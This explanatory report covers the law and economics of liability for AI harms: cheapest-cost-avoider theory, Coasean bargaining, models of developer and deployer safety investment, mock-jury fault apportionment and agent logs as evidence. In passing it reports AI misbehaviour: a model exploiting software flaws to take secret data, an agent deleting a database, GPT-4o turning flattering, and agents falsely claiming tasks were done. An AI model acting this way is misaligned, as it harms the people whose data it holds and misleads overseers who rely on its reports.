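If one party has to pay regardless of its conduct, the law must choose which one. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi argued for choosing the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider". Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that this argument is meant for accidents that any one of several parties could have prevented alone. The bakery's case is close to this. If the deployer keeps deleted files for 48 hours, extra copies at the accounting firm and the bakery add expense and prevent very little further loss. Naming one party avoids paying for the same protection three times. It also keeps everyone from assuming that somebody else has kept a copy.

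In 1972, Calabresi and Hirschoff developed the idea into a test for strict liability, as an alternative to Judge Hand's. Under their test, the court decides only which party was in the best position to weigh costs against benefits and act on the result, rather than weighing them itself. This is attractive for AI because a court can conclude that a developer knows more than anyone else about its own training without deciding how much training was enough.

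Choosing the party with the cheapest precaution can pick the wrong firm. In the two-firm example, the deployer's precaution costs half as much as the developer's but also prevents half as much harm. If only one firm is going to act, it should be the developer, because the total is then 160 rather than 180. Both precautions are worth having, however, so naming either firm alone misses the best total, 140. The same tension appears in the book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which favors liability for the party that can reduce harm most cheaply but warns that any party left without exposure will invest too little.

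Opinions differ on who the cheapest cost avoider is for AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that earlier economic studies tended to identify the developer. Those studies date from 2021 to 2023, before AI agents were widely on sale. Their conclusion may not apply to an agent that deletes files, because holding deleted files for two days is ordinary engineering, while nobody knows how to train a model never to delete the wrong thing. The developer seems the better candidate when a harm comes from the model's knowledge or its failure to refuse a request, as when it helps with a cyberattack. Kolt would consider both which party is better able to prevent a harm and which has more resources to remedy it, and these could be different parties.

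*Delegation Rights* therefore divides responsibility by the kind of failure. The agent's provider answers for actions outside the scope the customer authorized, the online platform where the agent acts answers for negligent basic security, and the customer answers for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. The paper offers this division only as one possibility and does not derive it from its model. Much of the division still depends on conduct, because nobody can say before an accident whether a platform's security was negligent or whether a customer knowingly overrode a warning.

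### Bargaining between the parties

Who the law makes pay might matter less than it seems, because the parties can trade. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagines a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it costs him the $3 he turns down. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him.

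A developer and a deployer can make the same kind of trade. If the developer alone is liable, the confirmation step saves it 50 and costs the deployer 30, so the developer could offer a discount of 40 to any deployer that adds one. Under the even split, the two firms could contract to take both precautions. The developer would then bear 85 (60 for the training and 25 in expected damages) and the deployer 55 (30 for the confirmation step and 25 in expected damages), while each would bear 100 if neither acted. The total cost to society is 140 under either rule. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* considers a similar case, in which making the provider of an AI model liable leaves investment unchanged because the provider recovers the cost through higher access fees.

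Coase thought real bargaining was costly, because people have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side has kept to it. Checking could be a serious obstacle here. A deployer can test a model before buying it but cannot easily check how the developer trained it, so a clause requiring "adequate safety training" might leave the deployer with the same problem as the court.

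Bargaining works even less well when the victim is not a party to the contract. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that contracts allocate risk only between the parties that sign them, and anyone else has to rely on the common law. A contract can correct a bad division of liability between the firms, but they will bargain only over losses they expect to bear. If victims could never collect anything, the developer and deployer would have no reason to pay for either precaution, and the total would be 200. If victims recovered half of their losses, the training would save the two firms 50 between them and the confirmation step 25, so they would still skip both.

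In principle, the potential victims could together pay 90 for the precautions themselves and save 150 in expected harm. But the bakery does not know which agents will handle its records, and it would have to organize thousands of other potential victims, each of which would prefer the others to pay. Coase saw the same difficulty with factory smoke, which affects so many people that private bargains may cost too much. He thought government regulation might do better in such cases, although he did not assume it would.

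Calabresi's argument is strongest in this situation. If bargaining would have led one party to take the precaution but is too expensive, a court can get the same result by making that party liable. A common objection is that a victim who expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. This objection is weaker when the victim does not know that an AI system is involved, since the victim could then do little. It is stronger in the case of the bakery, which could have kept a copy of its records for reasons unrelated to AI.

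### Making the AI deployer pay for everything

The recent forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* takes the idea of a single payer further than most legal scholars would. It responds to OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had exploited unknown software flaws to take secret information from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The post proposes that anyone who deploys an AI model should be liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. If a law depends on intent, the court would ask whether the AI had that intent, even if nobody at the company did.

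The post makes essentially Calabresi's argument. It says regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm bears full responsibility for it, regardless of fault, because that party then spends money on reducing the harm rather than on procedures that make it look blameless. The post presents this as a lesson of history but names no cases. The concern about such procedures has some support in the theory of uncertain legal standards.

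It is unclear who would count as the deployer when several firms are involved. In the post's examples, Anthropic is responsible for a copy of Claude that it runs on Google's hardware, and Google is responsible if it runs the Chinese model Kimi on its own. The test seems to be who runs the model. But many services, such as the bakery's filing agent, send requests to a model that the developer runs. The total in that example is 180 if the filing company counts as the deployer and 160 if the developer does. Reaching 140 would require a contract between the two companies.

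Such a contract is especially unlikely with an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download, because a deployer that downloaded the model free has no purchase price to bargain over. The rule itself would leave the developer with no liability. The post's author sees it as an advantage that companies could not avoid liability by using an open-weight model, since whoever runs the model would remain liable. A commenter objects that the rule would do almost nothing to stop other people from running a dangerous one.

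Most of the other objections concern criminal liability, which the author wants as well as civil liability. One commenter compares an AI to a dog, arguing that if it bites someone, the owner should pay the medical bills but not be treated as though they had intentionally bitten the victim. Another expects individuals to set up companies solely to run their AI systems, so that the companies would take the blame. These objections are weaker against the civil part of the proposal, and the first commenter calls the post mostly reasonable if it concerns only civil liability.

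*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that making a person pay for what an AI agent did deters nothing if that person could not practicably have prevented it. This problem applies to the civil version too. The paper is right about care but overlooks the activity level. A deployer that must pay for unpreventable harms still has a reason to release fewer agents, or to give them less access, until someone finds a way to prevent those harms.

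Perhaps the best argument for the proposal comes from another comment on the post. Under negligence, a company that investigates its model's risks may be creating evidence against itself, so it has a reason not to investigate. In the two-firm example, a developer that skips the training expects to pay 50 if a court would notice one time in three. If it ran tests and kept records that would prove the omission, it would have to spend 60 on the training or expect to pay 150, so it is better off without the records. A developer that is liable regardless of fault owes the same amount with or without them, and it can use the test results to reduce the harm it will have to pay for.

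## What do economic models of AI developers, deployers and users predict?

So far the developer and the deployer have each had a precaution to buy and a court to worry about. In practice they also have to agree on a price and keep up with competitors, and often neither can see what the other has done about safety. Economists and computer scientists have recently built models of AI that include some of these complications. They choose the players, the order of moves and what each player can observe, then work out what everyone would do to maximize their own gain. (The papers call the developer a provider, a generalist or a manufacturer, and often call the user an operator.)

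### A developer that sells to competing deployers

The model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy of the research institute INSAIT in Sofia, has one developer and several deployers that compete with each other. In Tsoy's example, the deployers are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. In the basic version of the model, the developer bears none of these costs. The players move in four steps:

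1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell.

Everyone sees what happened in the earlier steps. A deployer's cost per sale, before the access fee, is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the developer's safety data and k is the deployer's. The exponent ρ is below one because the developer's general data helps less with a particular deployer's task. The term a covers production and any accident costs that no amount of training would remove, while b measures the accident costs that training can reduce. Each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, in line with scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model's errors fall as its training data grows.

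The developer has a reason to invest in safety even though it pays for no accidents, because it can charge deployers more for a safer model. But it will tend to invest too little, because it pays for training before it bargains over the fee. Suppose $1.2 million of training would save each of ten deployers $200,000 in accident costs (invented figures), or $2 million in total. If bargaining splits each deployer's gain evenly, the developer collects an extra $100,000 from each. That comes to $1 million, which is less than the training costs, so the developer does not do it. The deployers would be willing to cover the $200,000 shortfall together, but each negotiates separately.

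The shortfall can be large. Suppose deployers pay flat subscription fees, the developer gets half of each deployer's gain and ρ is one half. If the deployers would still do some training of their own even with the ideal amount from the developer, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's total profit. (The developer does even worse with fees that rise with use, since these discourage deployers from using the model.)

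The final product can be just as safe when the developer underinvests in training, because the deployers can make up for what the developer leaves out. Each of them then pays for work that the developer could have done once. But each deployer trains only until another dollar of training would save that deployer less than a dollar. If the ideal amount of training by the developer would have gone beyond that level, the developer's underinvestment makes the final product less safe.

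Competition has mixed effects on training. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so deployers generally train more than would maximize the industry's profits. But with more competitors, each deployer sells less and has less reason to pay for training.

These comparisons leave out uncompensated harm to customers. Including it does not always raise the ideal amount of training, because of the same activity-level problem. Safer chatbots are cheaper to run, so deployers sell more, and each additional sale brings some accidents that training cannot prevent.

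### Liability passed on through access fees

In an appendix, Tsoy makes the developer liable as well. The effect depends on whether the law moves a cost that deployers already pay or adds one that neither party paid before.

Suppose accidents cost a deployer $100,000 a year and a new law moves $40,000 of this to the developer. The developer raises its fee by the same amount. Accidents still cost the two companies $100,000 in total, so neither has more to gain from extra training than before, and their investment and profits stay the same.

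A law can also add a cost, for instance by letting victims like the bakery sue when they previously could not. With fees that rise with use, the total amount of training then depends on the product

(1 − a − w − aₚ)(b + bₚ),

where w is the cost of running the model, aₚ is the new liability for accidents that training cannot prevent and bₚ is the new liability that training can reduce. All of these are costs per sale, as a fraction of the most that any customer would pay. The first bracket is roughly the profitability of the product, and the second is how much training can save.

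Suppose the brackets are 0.5 and 0.02 before the law changes, for a product of 0.01. If the new liability has an unavoidable part of 0.05 and an avoidable part of 0.01, the product rises to 0.45 × 0.03 = 0.0135, and the firms train more. If the avoidable part is only 0.001, the product falls to 0.45 × 0.021 = 0.00945, and they train less. Damages for unpreventable accidents make the service more expensive. Deployers therefore sell less of it, and training that makes each sale safer pays off on fewer sales.

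The formulas also imply that, as long as the deployers do some training of their own, the size of the liability does not affect how much training the developer does. All of the extra training comes from the deployers, because a liable developer bargains over how much the deployers will train as well as over the fee. A law that made the developer pay might therefore mainly change how much deployers spend on training.

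That result assumes that the developer and each deployer can agree on an amount of training and hold each other to it. Coase thought this sort of contract was costly to write and enforce. If they can manage it, a statute that only makes the developer pay instead of the deployer should mostly change prices. If they cannot, the law's choice of who pays matters more.

### When a weak requirement makes the product less safe

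Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model safety requirements rather than liability. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels for the developer, the deployer or both. The two firms then agree on how to split their revenue. The developer builds an AI system with some level of safety, and the deployer sees that level and can add to it. If either firm walks away, both earn nothing. The simplest version of the model has no accidents. Customers pay in proportion to the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

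The table uses the paper's simplest cost and revenue figures and an even split of revenue.

| Requirement | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| At least 0.4 from the deployer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| At least 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

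With no requirement, the deployer adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the developer does, so a developer that invested nothing would have a product at 0.25 and much less revenue. If the deployer must bring the product to 0.4, the developer can stop investing and still collect half the revenue from a product at 0.4. The deployer then makes the entire safety investment and keeps just enough profit to stay in business. In this example, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than no requirement would. Laufer and colleagues prove that some requirement will reduce safety in this way however the firms split their revenue, as long as each gets a share.

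The last row shows that requirements on both firms can double the level of safety and also raise both profits. The firms could not achieve this by promising each other to invest more, because each receives only half of the revenue its investment brings in and would be tempted to invest less, as it would if it bore a fixed share of a loss. This may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

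Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model, which assumes quadratic costs and does not directly model competition and bargaining. The earlier model does include bargaining, but the firms bargain over shares of revenue before either has invested. In Tsoy's model, the firms agree on a fee after the developer has finished training, so a developer that left more of the work to deployers could charge less. It seems at least as important that deployers in Tsoy's model already make up for whatever the developer leaves out, so a requirement at or below the level they would reach anyway has no effect. A stricter requirement never lowers the developer's investment, though it might lead deployers not to use AI at all.

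Both models are realistic in some respects. Developers usually set prices for models they have already trained, as in Tsoy's model. But many deployers probably cannot retrain a model well enough to fill any gap in safety the developer leaves, so the result of Laufer and colleagues is hard to dismiss. That result may also matter for liability, because developers would be similarly tempted to leave safety work to deployers if courts held deployers to a modest standard of care and did not hold developers liable.

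### When the user can check the output

In both of these models, the parties can see how safe the AI is when they make their decisions, but a doctor who asks an AI system for a diagnosis usually cannot. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies this situation. The developer invests in accuracy and sets a price. An expert, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, sees the price but not the investment and decides whether to buy. The AI then recommends for or against a risky course of action. The expert can pay to check whether the recommendation is a hallucination, meaning a plausible output based on false information, before deciding what to do. In an example from the 2025 version of the paper, an engineer might notice that an AI's bridge design is too low for ships to pass beneath.

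The paper includes a set of illustrative values, which could describe a doctor who is considering surgery. Surgery earns the doctor $4,000. In 30% of cases it would do the patient $20,000 of harm and cost the doctor another $4,000 in lost reputation. The AI is right whenever its information is sound, and half the time when it is hallucinating. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations. If the AI's information is sound 60% of the time, the doctor's choice looks like this:

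| | Follows the AI without checking | Checks before operating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harming the patient | 6% | 1.2% |
| Doctor's average gain if the doctor is liable | $1,040 | $1,430 |
| Doctor's average gain if the developer is liable | $2,240 | $1,670 |

The gains exclude the price of the AI. A liable doctor checks the AI's recommendation, but if the developer pays instead, the doctor does better by operating whenever the AI recommends it. De Chiara and colleagues show more generally that user liability leads users to check exactly when checking is worth its cost, because the user bears all the consequences of the decision. With these values, a liable doctor would ignore an AI that was less than about 14% accurate, check one between 14% and 89%, and trust one above 89%.

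But under user liability, the developer invests nothing in improving the AI's accuracy. The doctor cannot see how accurate the AI is, so the developer could not charge more for a better one, and without liability it has no other reason to improve it. If the developer is liable, each additional percentage point of accuracy saves it an average of $30 in damages. Under the paper's cost assumptions, it would raise accuracy from 60% to about 72%. This is still below the ideal level, because the developer ignores the benefit to the doctor.

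The law can thus make either the user or the developer careful, but not both. In this example, user liability gives the larger total gain if the baseline accuracy, which the developer gets without investing, is between about 14% and 65%, and developer liability does above 65%. More generally, user liability can be better only if it gets users to check. As AI improves, checking becomes less useful, and at some point the law should switch to holding the developer liable.

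The rule with the larger total gain can be less safe. With a baseline accuracy of 80%, developer liability gives the larger gain, partly because the doctor saves the cost of checking, but it leaves a 1.6% chance of harm, compared with 0.6% under user liability. If the harm were $200,000 instead of $20,000, checking would be worth its cost until the AI was more than 99% accurate.

The conflict disappears if everyone can observe the AI's accuracy. A liable user will then pay more for a more accurate system, and the developer invests the efficient amount without being liable itself. Reliable public testing could therefore do part of the work of developer liability, provided that users can pay for the harm they cause. (Users who cannot pay need a different rule.)

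Better checking can make the AI worse. If the developer is liable but the doctor catches four out of five hallucinations, another percentage point of accuracy saves the developer $6 instead of $30, so the developer may invest too little in accuracy.

An expert with a valuable reputation may check the AI even if the developer is liable, but this does not always lead to better decisions. If the AI is quite inaccurate, such an expert may use and check a system that a liable expert would sensibly ignore. In other cases, the expert avoids a useful system because they know they would not find checking it worthwhile once the developer is liable, and they fear that an error would hurt their reputation.

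One compromise is to hold the user liable if the user did not check the AI's output, and the developer liable if the user did. De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule, which resembles the combined rule that worked well in the two-firm example, leads to too much checking, because a user can escape the entire loss by doing a check that is not worth the effort. If the AI is accurate enough that users do not bother to check, the developer escapes liability and stops investing. A court may also be able to verify that a doctor checked but not what the doctor found. A doctor with little reputation at stake might then discover a hallucination and operate anyway, since the check has already moved the liability to the developer. Splitting the loss in fixed shares gives each party part of the incentive it needs, as in the general theory.

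If an activity is worthwhile even without advice from AI, users follow a favorable recommendation without checking it, whichever rule applies. Developer liability is then always better, because only that rule makes the developer invest.

Developers can also accept liability by contract. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over the output of its AI software. The model suggests that such an indemnity can attract customers and commit the developer to investing more, since it will pay for its own mistakes.

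The model fits a chatbot better than an agent. A doctor can check a chatbot's diagnosis before acting on it, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, leaving little time to check. Users of agents would have to approve risky steps in advance, which they can do only if the deployer lets them.

### When the user trusts the AI too much

Users in the models described so far make no systematic mistakes about how good the AI is, but in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) they can overestimate it. The developer chooses the accuracy and price of a system that makes predictions, for instance about whether a patient has cancer. The user decides whether to buy it and how much thought to give to the consequences, such as whether an expensive treatment would help a patient who has cancer. Nobody else can observe this effort, so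 a negligence rule cannot require it.

If users judge the system's accuracy correctly, full user liability is best. Users will pay less for a system if they expect to owe more in damages, so the developer bears the cost of its errors through the price. The same reasoning applies in the model of De Chiara and colleagues when accuracy is public.

If users overestimate the AI's accuracy, they think too little, and the developer can profit from their mistake. It may invest too little, or too much if users exaggerate the value of further improvements. Making the developer pay part of the damages usually brings its investment closer to the efficient level, and under some conditions also makes users think harder. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, also supports sharing liability, because users in its model pay too little attention.

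The evidence for overreliance is mixed. Obidzinski and Oytana cite one study in which managers relied too much on AI advice, one in which radiologists used it too little, and one in which child-protection workers did neither to a significant degree. The best division of liability may therefore differ between professions, and a single rule fixed in advance would then suit some of them poorly.

### When control moves to the developer

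In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) use legal and economic argument rather than a formal model. They observe that as AI systems become more autonomous, control passes from owners and users to producers. It can also become unclear when a human supervisor should step in, because the systems' errors are hard to foresee. They conclude that moving more responsibility to producers may be justified. They are less persuaded by the argument that AI involves too many companies for existing law to handle, since cars also involve many companies.

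*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* reports that economic studies of AI liability find users can do less to prevent harm as a system becomes more autonomous or as the developer's knowledge advantage grows. The studies are less conclusive about whether greater developer liability would slow innovation or the adoption of safer technology.

De Chiara and colleagues also expect liability to move toward developers over time, but for a different reason. In their model, users could still check the AI, but it becomes accurate enough that checking is no longer worth the effort. For a system that is autonomous but unreliable, Buiten and colleagues' argument would support holding the developer liable, while De Chiara and colleagues' model could still support user liability if that made users check. An AI agent with broad permissions and occasional destructive errors may be such a system.

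Buiten (2024), in *Product liability for defective AI*, suggests that courts judge whether a product was defective partly by how much control the producer and the user each had and how aware each was of the risk. Liability could then shift with control instead of always falling on the same party, but firms would find it harder to predict who would pay.

### Who invests more under which rule

The results in the table are predictions from assumptions, not measurements of what AI companies spend. The models leave out catastrophic harm or treat it only indirectly. Tsoy explicitly excludes it because scaling laws describe frequent small errors better than rare disasters. The models with human users assume that whoever is liable can pay in full, which fails if a disaster costs more than the company is worth. Laufer and colleagues describe safety with a single number, so a product that makes many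 small errors looks the same as one that very rarely causes a catastrophe.

| Model | Rule | Developer's investment | Deployer's or user's investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Existing liability moves from deployer to developer | Unchanged | Unchanged, but access fees rise |
| Tsoy | Developer gets new liability, mostly for preventable accidents | Unchanged if deployers also train, otherwise higher | Higher if deployers already train |
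| Laufer and colleagues | Weak requirement on the deployer only | Lower | Higher, but final safety falls |
| Laufer and colleagues | Suitable requirements on both | Higher | Higher |
| De Chiara and colleagues | User liable, accuracy hidden | None | Efficient checking |
| De Chiara and colleagues | Developer liable, accuracy hidden | Some, but less than efficient | Often too little checking |
| De Chiara and colleagues | User liable, accuracy public | Efficient | Efficient checking |
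| Obidzinski and Oytana | Shared liability, user overestimates accuracy | Usually closer to efficient | Sometimes higher |

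## How well can juries and courts apportion fault after an AI system causes harm?

To divide a loss according to fault, a court has to find out what each party did, decide whether that was careful enough, and assign each a percentage of the loss. The economic models mostly assume that courts get this right, or that they make mistakes with a known probability. Experiments with mock jurors and judges give some idea of the mistakes people make, but none measured how firms respond.

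### Blame that jurors put on the AI system

In November 2026, Tin Trung Nguyen and four colleagues reported an experiment on AI cases in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant judged two of four invented lawsuits, all over a $100,000 loss. In one, which resembled the bakery's case, an electronics store shared a server with a restaurant. The restaurant's owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it made room on the server by deleting the store's order records. The store's owner had ignored two emails advising him to back up his data. The other cases involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a man with a kidney condition who fasted on a friend's advice while following an AI-written diet, and an unpublished novel that leaked through an AI system's training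 data.

Participants first learned a simplified legal test. Conduct counted as fault if it showed a lack of care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. They then went through three phases:

1. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.
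3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could revise them while a calculator showed what each defendant would owe.

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one of them. The system received some fault in 97 of 389 individual judgments, most often for the leaked novel and the deleted data, the two cases in which the deployer's product had contributed to the harm. One participant gave the system 65% of the fault for deleting business data without checking with anyone, and did not separately blame the company that made it. People who thought everyday AI systems had more self-control or feeling were hardly more likely to blame the system.

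Nguyen and colleagues used two measures of where this blame went in phase 2. Their absolute measure is based on the assumption that the deployer should take over all of the AI system's share, so any part that goes to the victim or the user counts as "leakage". By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments: to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17.

Their proportional measure is less demanding. If the AI system's share was a%, it multiplies each of the other shares by 100/(100 − a), which keeps their ratios the same and brings the total back to 100%. Only what the victim or user receives beyond this counts as leakage. That happened in 26 of 95 judgments. (In two others the AI system had received all of the fault, so there was nothing to rescale.)

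Three participants who gave identical answers about the leaked novel in phase 1 show the difference.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, phase 1 | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| Participant A, phase 2 | 10% | 55% | 35% | | None |
| Participant B, phase 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | | Absolute only |
| Participant C, phase 2 | 25% | 30% | 45% | | Both |

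Under proportionate liability, participant B's deployer pays $47,000 instead of the $55,000 it would owe if the AI system's fault were reassigned to it. The user owes $6,000 more and the victim recovers $2,000 less. Suppose a deployer expects shares like these after every accident and could spend $4,000 on a safeguard that prevents $8,000 of expected harm. The safeguard saves the deployer $4,400 if its share is 55% but only $3,760 if its share is 47%, so the deployer buys it only if it expects the larger share. Participant C's deployer benefits even more, because its share is lower than it was when some of the fault was assigned to the AI system.

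It is debatable which measure should be used to decide whether a judgment was mistaken. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an employer takes on all of an employee's share of fault, but they do not commit to treating AI the same way. When a defendant is bankrupt or immune, American law more often rescales the remaining shares in proportion. By that standard, about a quarter of the judgments were wrong rather than three-quarters. But if the AI system's apparent fault comes from how the company trained and designed it, the three-quarters figure matters more for safety investment.

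The participants were better at ranking the parties by fault than at measuring each party's share. They had answered whether each party caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. Among parties who had contributed unintentionally, the one with more of these factors against it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if shares were assigned at random. Parties with identical factors received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. This inconsistency is a problem for proportionate liability, under which a firm's share of fault determines what it pays.

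A real jury might do better. These participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, read a one-paragraph description online, heard no lawyers and did not deliberate. In every case, the same invented company had both developed and deployed the AI system, so the results don't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer, a division that a Colorado law will require in some discrimination cases from 2027.

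### Whether jurors adjust fault to decide who gets paid

In some states, a small change in the percentage of fault assigned to a party can sharply change what that party recovers or owes. A victim may recover nothing if found 1% at fault under some states' rules, or 50% at fault under others. A defendant found 51% at fault may be liable for the whole award. If jurors adjusted their findings to reach the payment they wanted, a firm's share would depend partly on their sympathies and less on its precautions.

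Judgments rarely crossed such a threshold in phase 3. Among participants who learned of one, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only rules without thresholds. Nine of the 10 crossings in the first group helped the victim. None of the four rules tested had a clear effect on its own, but together they raised the chance of a finding in the victim's favor by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

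The participants who crossed a threshold did not mention money in their explanations. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had assured the user that the data would be safe, although the case description mentioned no such assurance. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and otherwise repeated an earlier explanation. In a 2012 study of real verdicts, Best and Donohue found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would bar the victim from recovering damages, but the cases in those states may also have differed in other ways.

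Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for deployers and users who were careless with generative AI. If participant B's user had no money, the victim could then collect $88,000 from the deployer, the full loss minus the victim's own 12% share. The deployer would also have more reason to guard against its users' mistakes. The proposal does not help when jurors shift blame only to the victim. The researchers also accept that it could burden smaller companies.

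The researchers think jurors are unlikely to invent fault to make a wealthy deployer pay. However, jurors might mistakenly find fault where there is none. Among participants who judged both the kidnapping and the diet cases, 13 of 106 judgments in phase 2 assigned some fault to a deployer that the researchers had designed to have none. If the award were $100,000, a mistaken finding of 5% fault would cost the deployer $5,000 under proportionate liability, but could cost it nearly the entire award under joint and several liability.

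### Judging a precaution after the accident

Jurors also know that an accident happened, which the firm did not know when it chose its precautions. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested 76 Stanford undergraduates to see how much this knowledge matters.

The students listened to about half an hour of recorded testimony on a new drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator on duty through the winter to raise the bridge when ice or debris blocked the river. A flood would do about $1 million of damage, so by Judge Hand's test, the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Some students acted as a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after the city had decided against hiring one and a flood had damaged a bakery.

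Of the 25 planners, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) held the city liable for not having done so. The judge warned roughly half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have turned out differently, but 56% of this group still held the city liable, compared with 58% of the rest. The students decided alone, and the jurors received no instruction on the burden of proof, which may have widened the gap between planners and jurors.

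*Hindsight bias and law*, a review by Giroux, Coburn, Harley and colleagues (2016), found that hindsight bias affects five areas of law, including negligence and medical malpractice. Evidence on professional judges was sparse and mixed for a long time. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 experiment in which 84 German judges considered a criminal case. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm was more foreseeable and found negligence more often than those who didn't.

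Kamin and Rachlinski conclude that firms will respond by spending too much on safety, but a firm overspends only on precautions that also protect it in court when an accident happens anyway. If the true chance of a flood was 5%, leaving the bridge unattended would cost the city an average of $50,000 a year even if it lost every lawsuit, which is less than the operator's pay.

In an earlier example, an AI developer could spend $100,000 on tests that left a 2% chance of a $10 million accident, or $150,000 on tests that prevented only another $10,000 of expected harm. Jurors who have just heard about an accident might believe the extra tests would have lowered the risk by a full percentage point, and so find the developer negligent for choosing the cheaper program. If the developer expects this, the cheaper program costs it $300,000, including expected damages, while the more expensive one costs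 $150,000.

The extra $50,000 may not buy any safety, because the developer would gain just as much from an outside risk assessment that impressed jurors but changed nothing about the model. Kamin and Rachlinski did not study such documents, so this is an inference, but *Jurors use mental state information to assess breach in negligence cases* offers some support for it. In those experiments, mock jurors gave lower negligence ratings if they heard that the defendant had thought the risk was low, so a firm could benefit from having reassuring reports on file.

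Some of what looks like bias may be sensible inference. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for not systematically considering whether an outcome is evidence of the earlier risk. Suppose a new filing agent is equally likely to be a safe kind that wrongly deletes records in 1% of jobs or a dangerous kind that does so in 10%. If it wrongly deletes records on its first job, the chance that it is the dangerous kind rises from 50% to 91%. The deletion is good evidence about the agent, but negligence depends on what the deployer should have known before that job.

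Markus Kneer argues, based on another series of experiments, that people's ordinary idea of reasonable conduct includes how things turned out. If he is right, jurors are using a different concept from the one in law, and warning them about bias may not help. For a firm deciding how much to spend on safety, the explanation matters less than the prediction that a jury will judge it more harshly after an accident.

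### What an agent's records can prove

Even an unbiased court needs to know what happened. Yao treats the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, actions and approvals, as the main evidence about an AI agent. The court would ask whether the user had set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent's permissions covered the act, and whether the act was high-risk and went ahead without confirmation. In the bakery's case, the log might show that the service never offered a confirmation step, which would suggest that the deployer was at fault, or that the employee had switched the step off, which would suggest that the accounting firm was. Yao has not yet tested the approach against court decisions.

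A log of an AI agent's actions may not show why it took them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says investigators also need technical documentation, a history of changes to the system and details of the tools the agent used. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds access credentials, which help establish whose authority the agent was using. A model's written reasoning can also help, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

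Training is hard for a court to judge partly because even the developer may not know how it shaped the model. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

An AI agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which agents sometimes reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

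Logs can also be incomplete or false. A digital signature can reveal that someone changed a log afterward, but not that the software failed to record something. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. Checks on a log kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. Even an accurate log may not settle the legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record has to connect events to the legal category in dispute. An entry showing that the agent deleted a folder does not establish that the employee had authorized the deletion.

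### Who holds the evidence

The bakery would have almost none of these records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build the logging and that deployers configure and protect it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that if several companies run parts of a system, each has only part of the record. The accounting firm may be the only party that knows which permissions it gave the agent.

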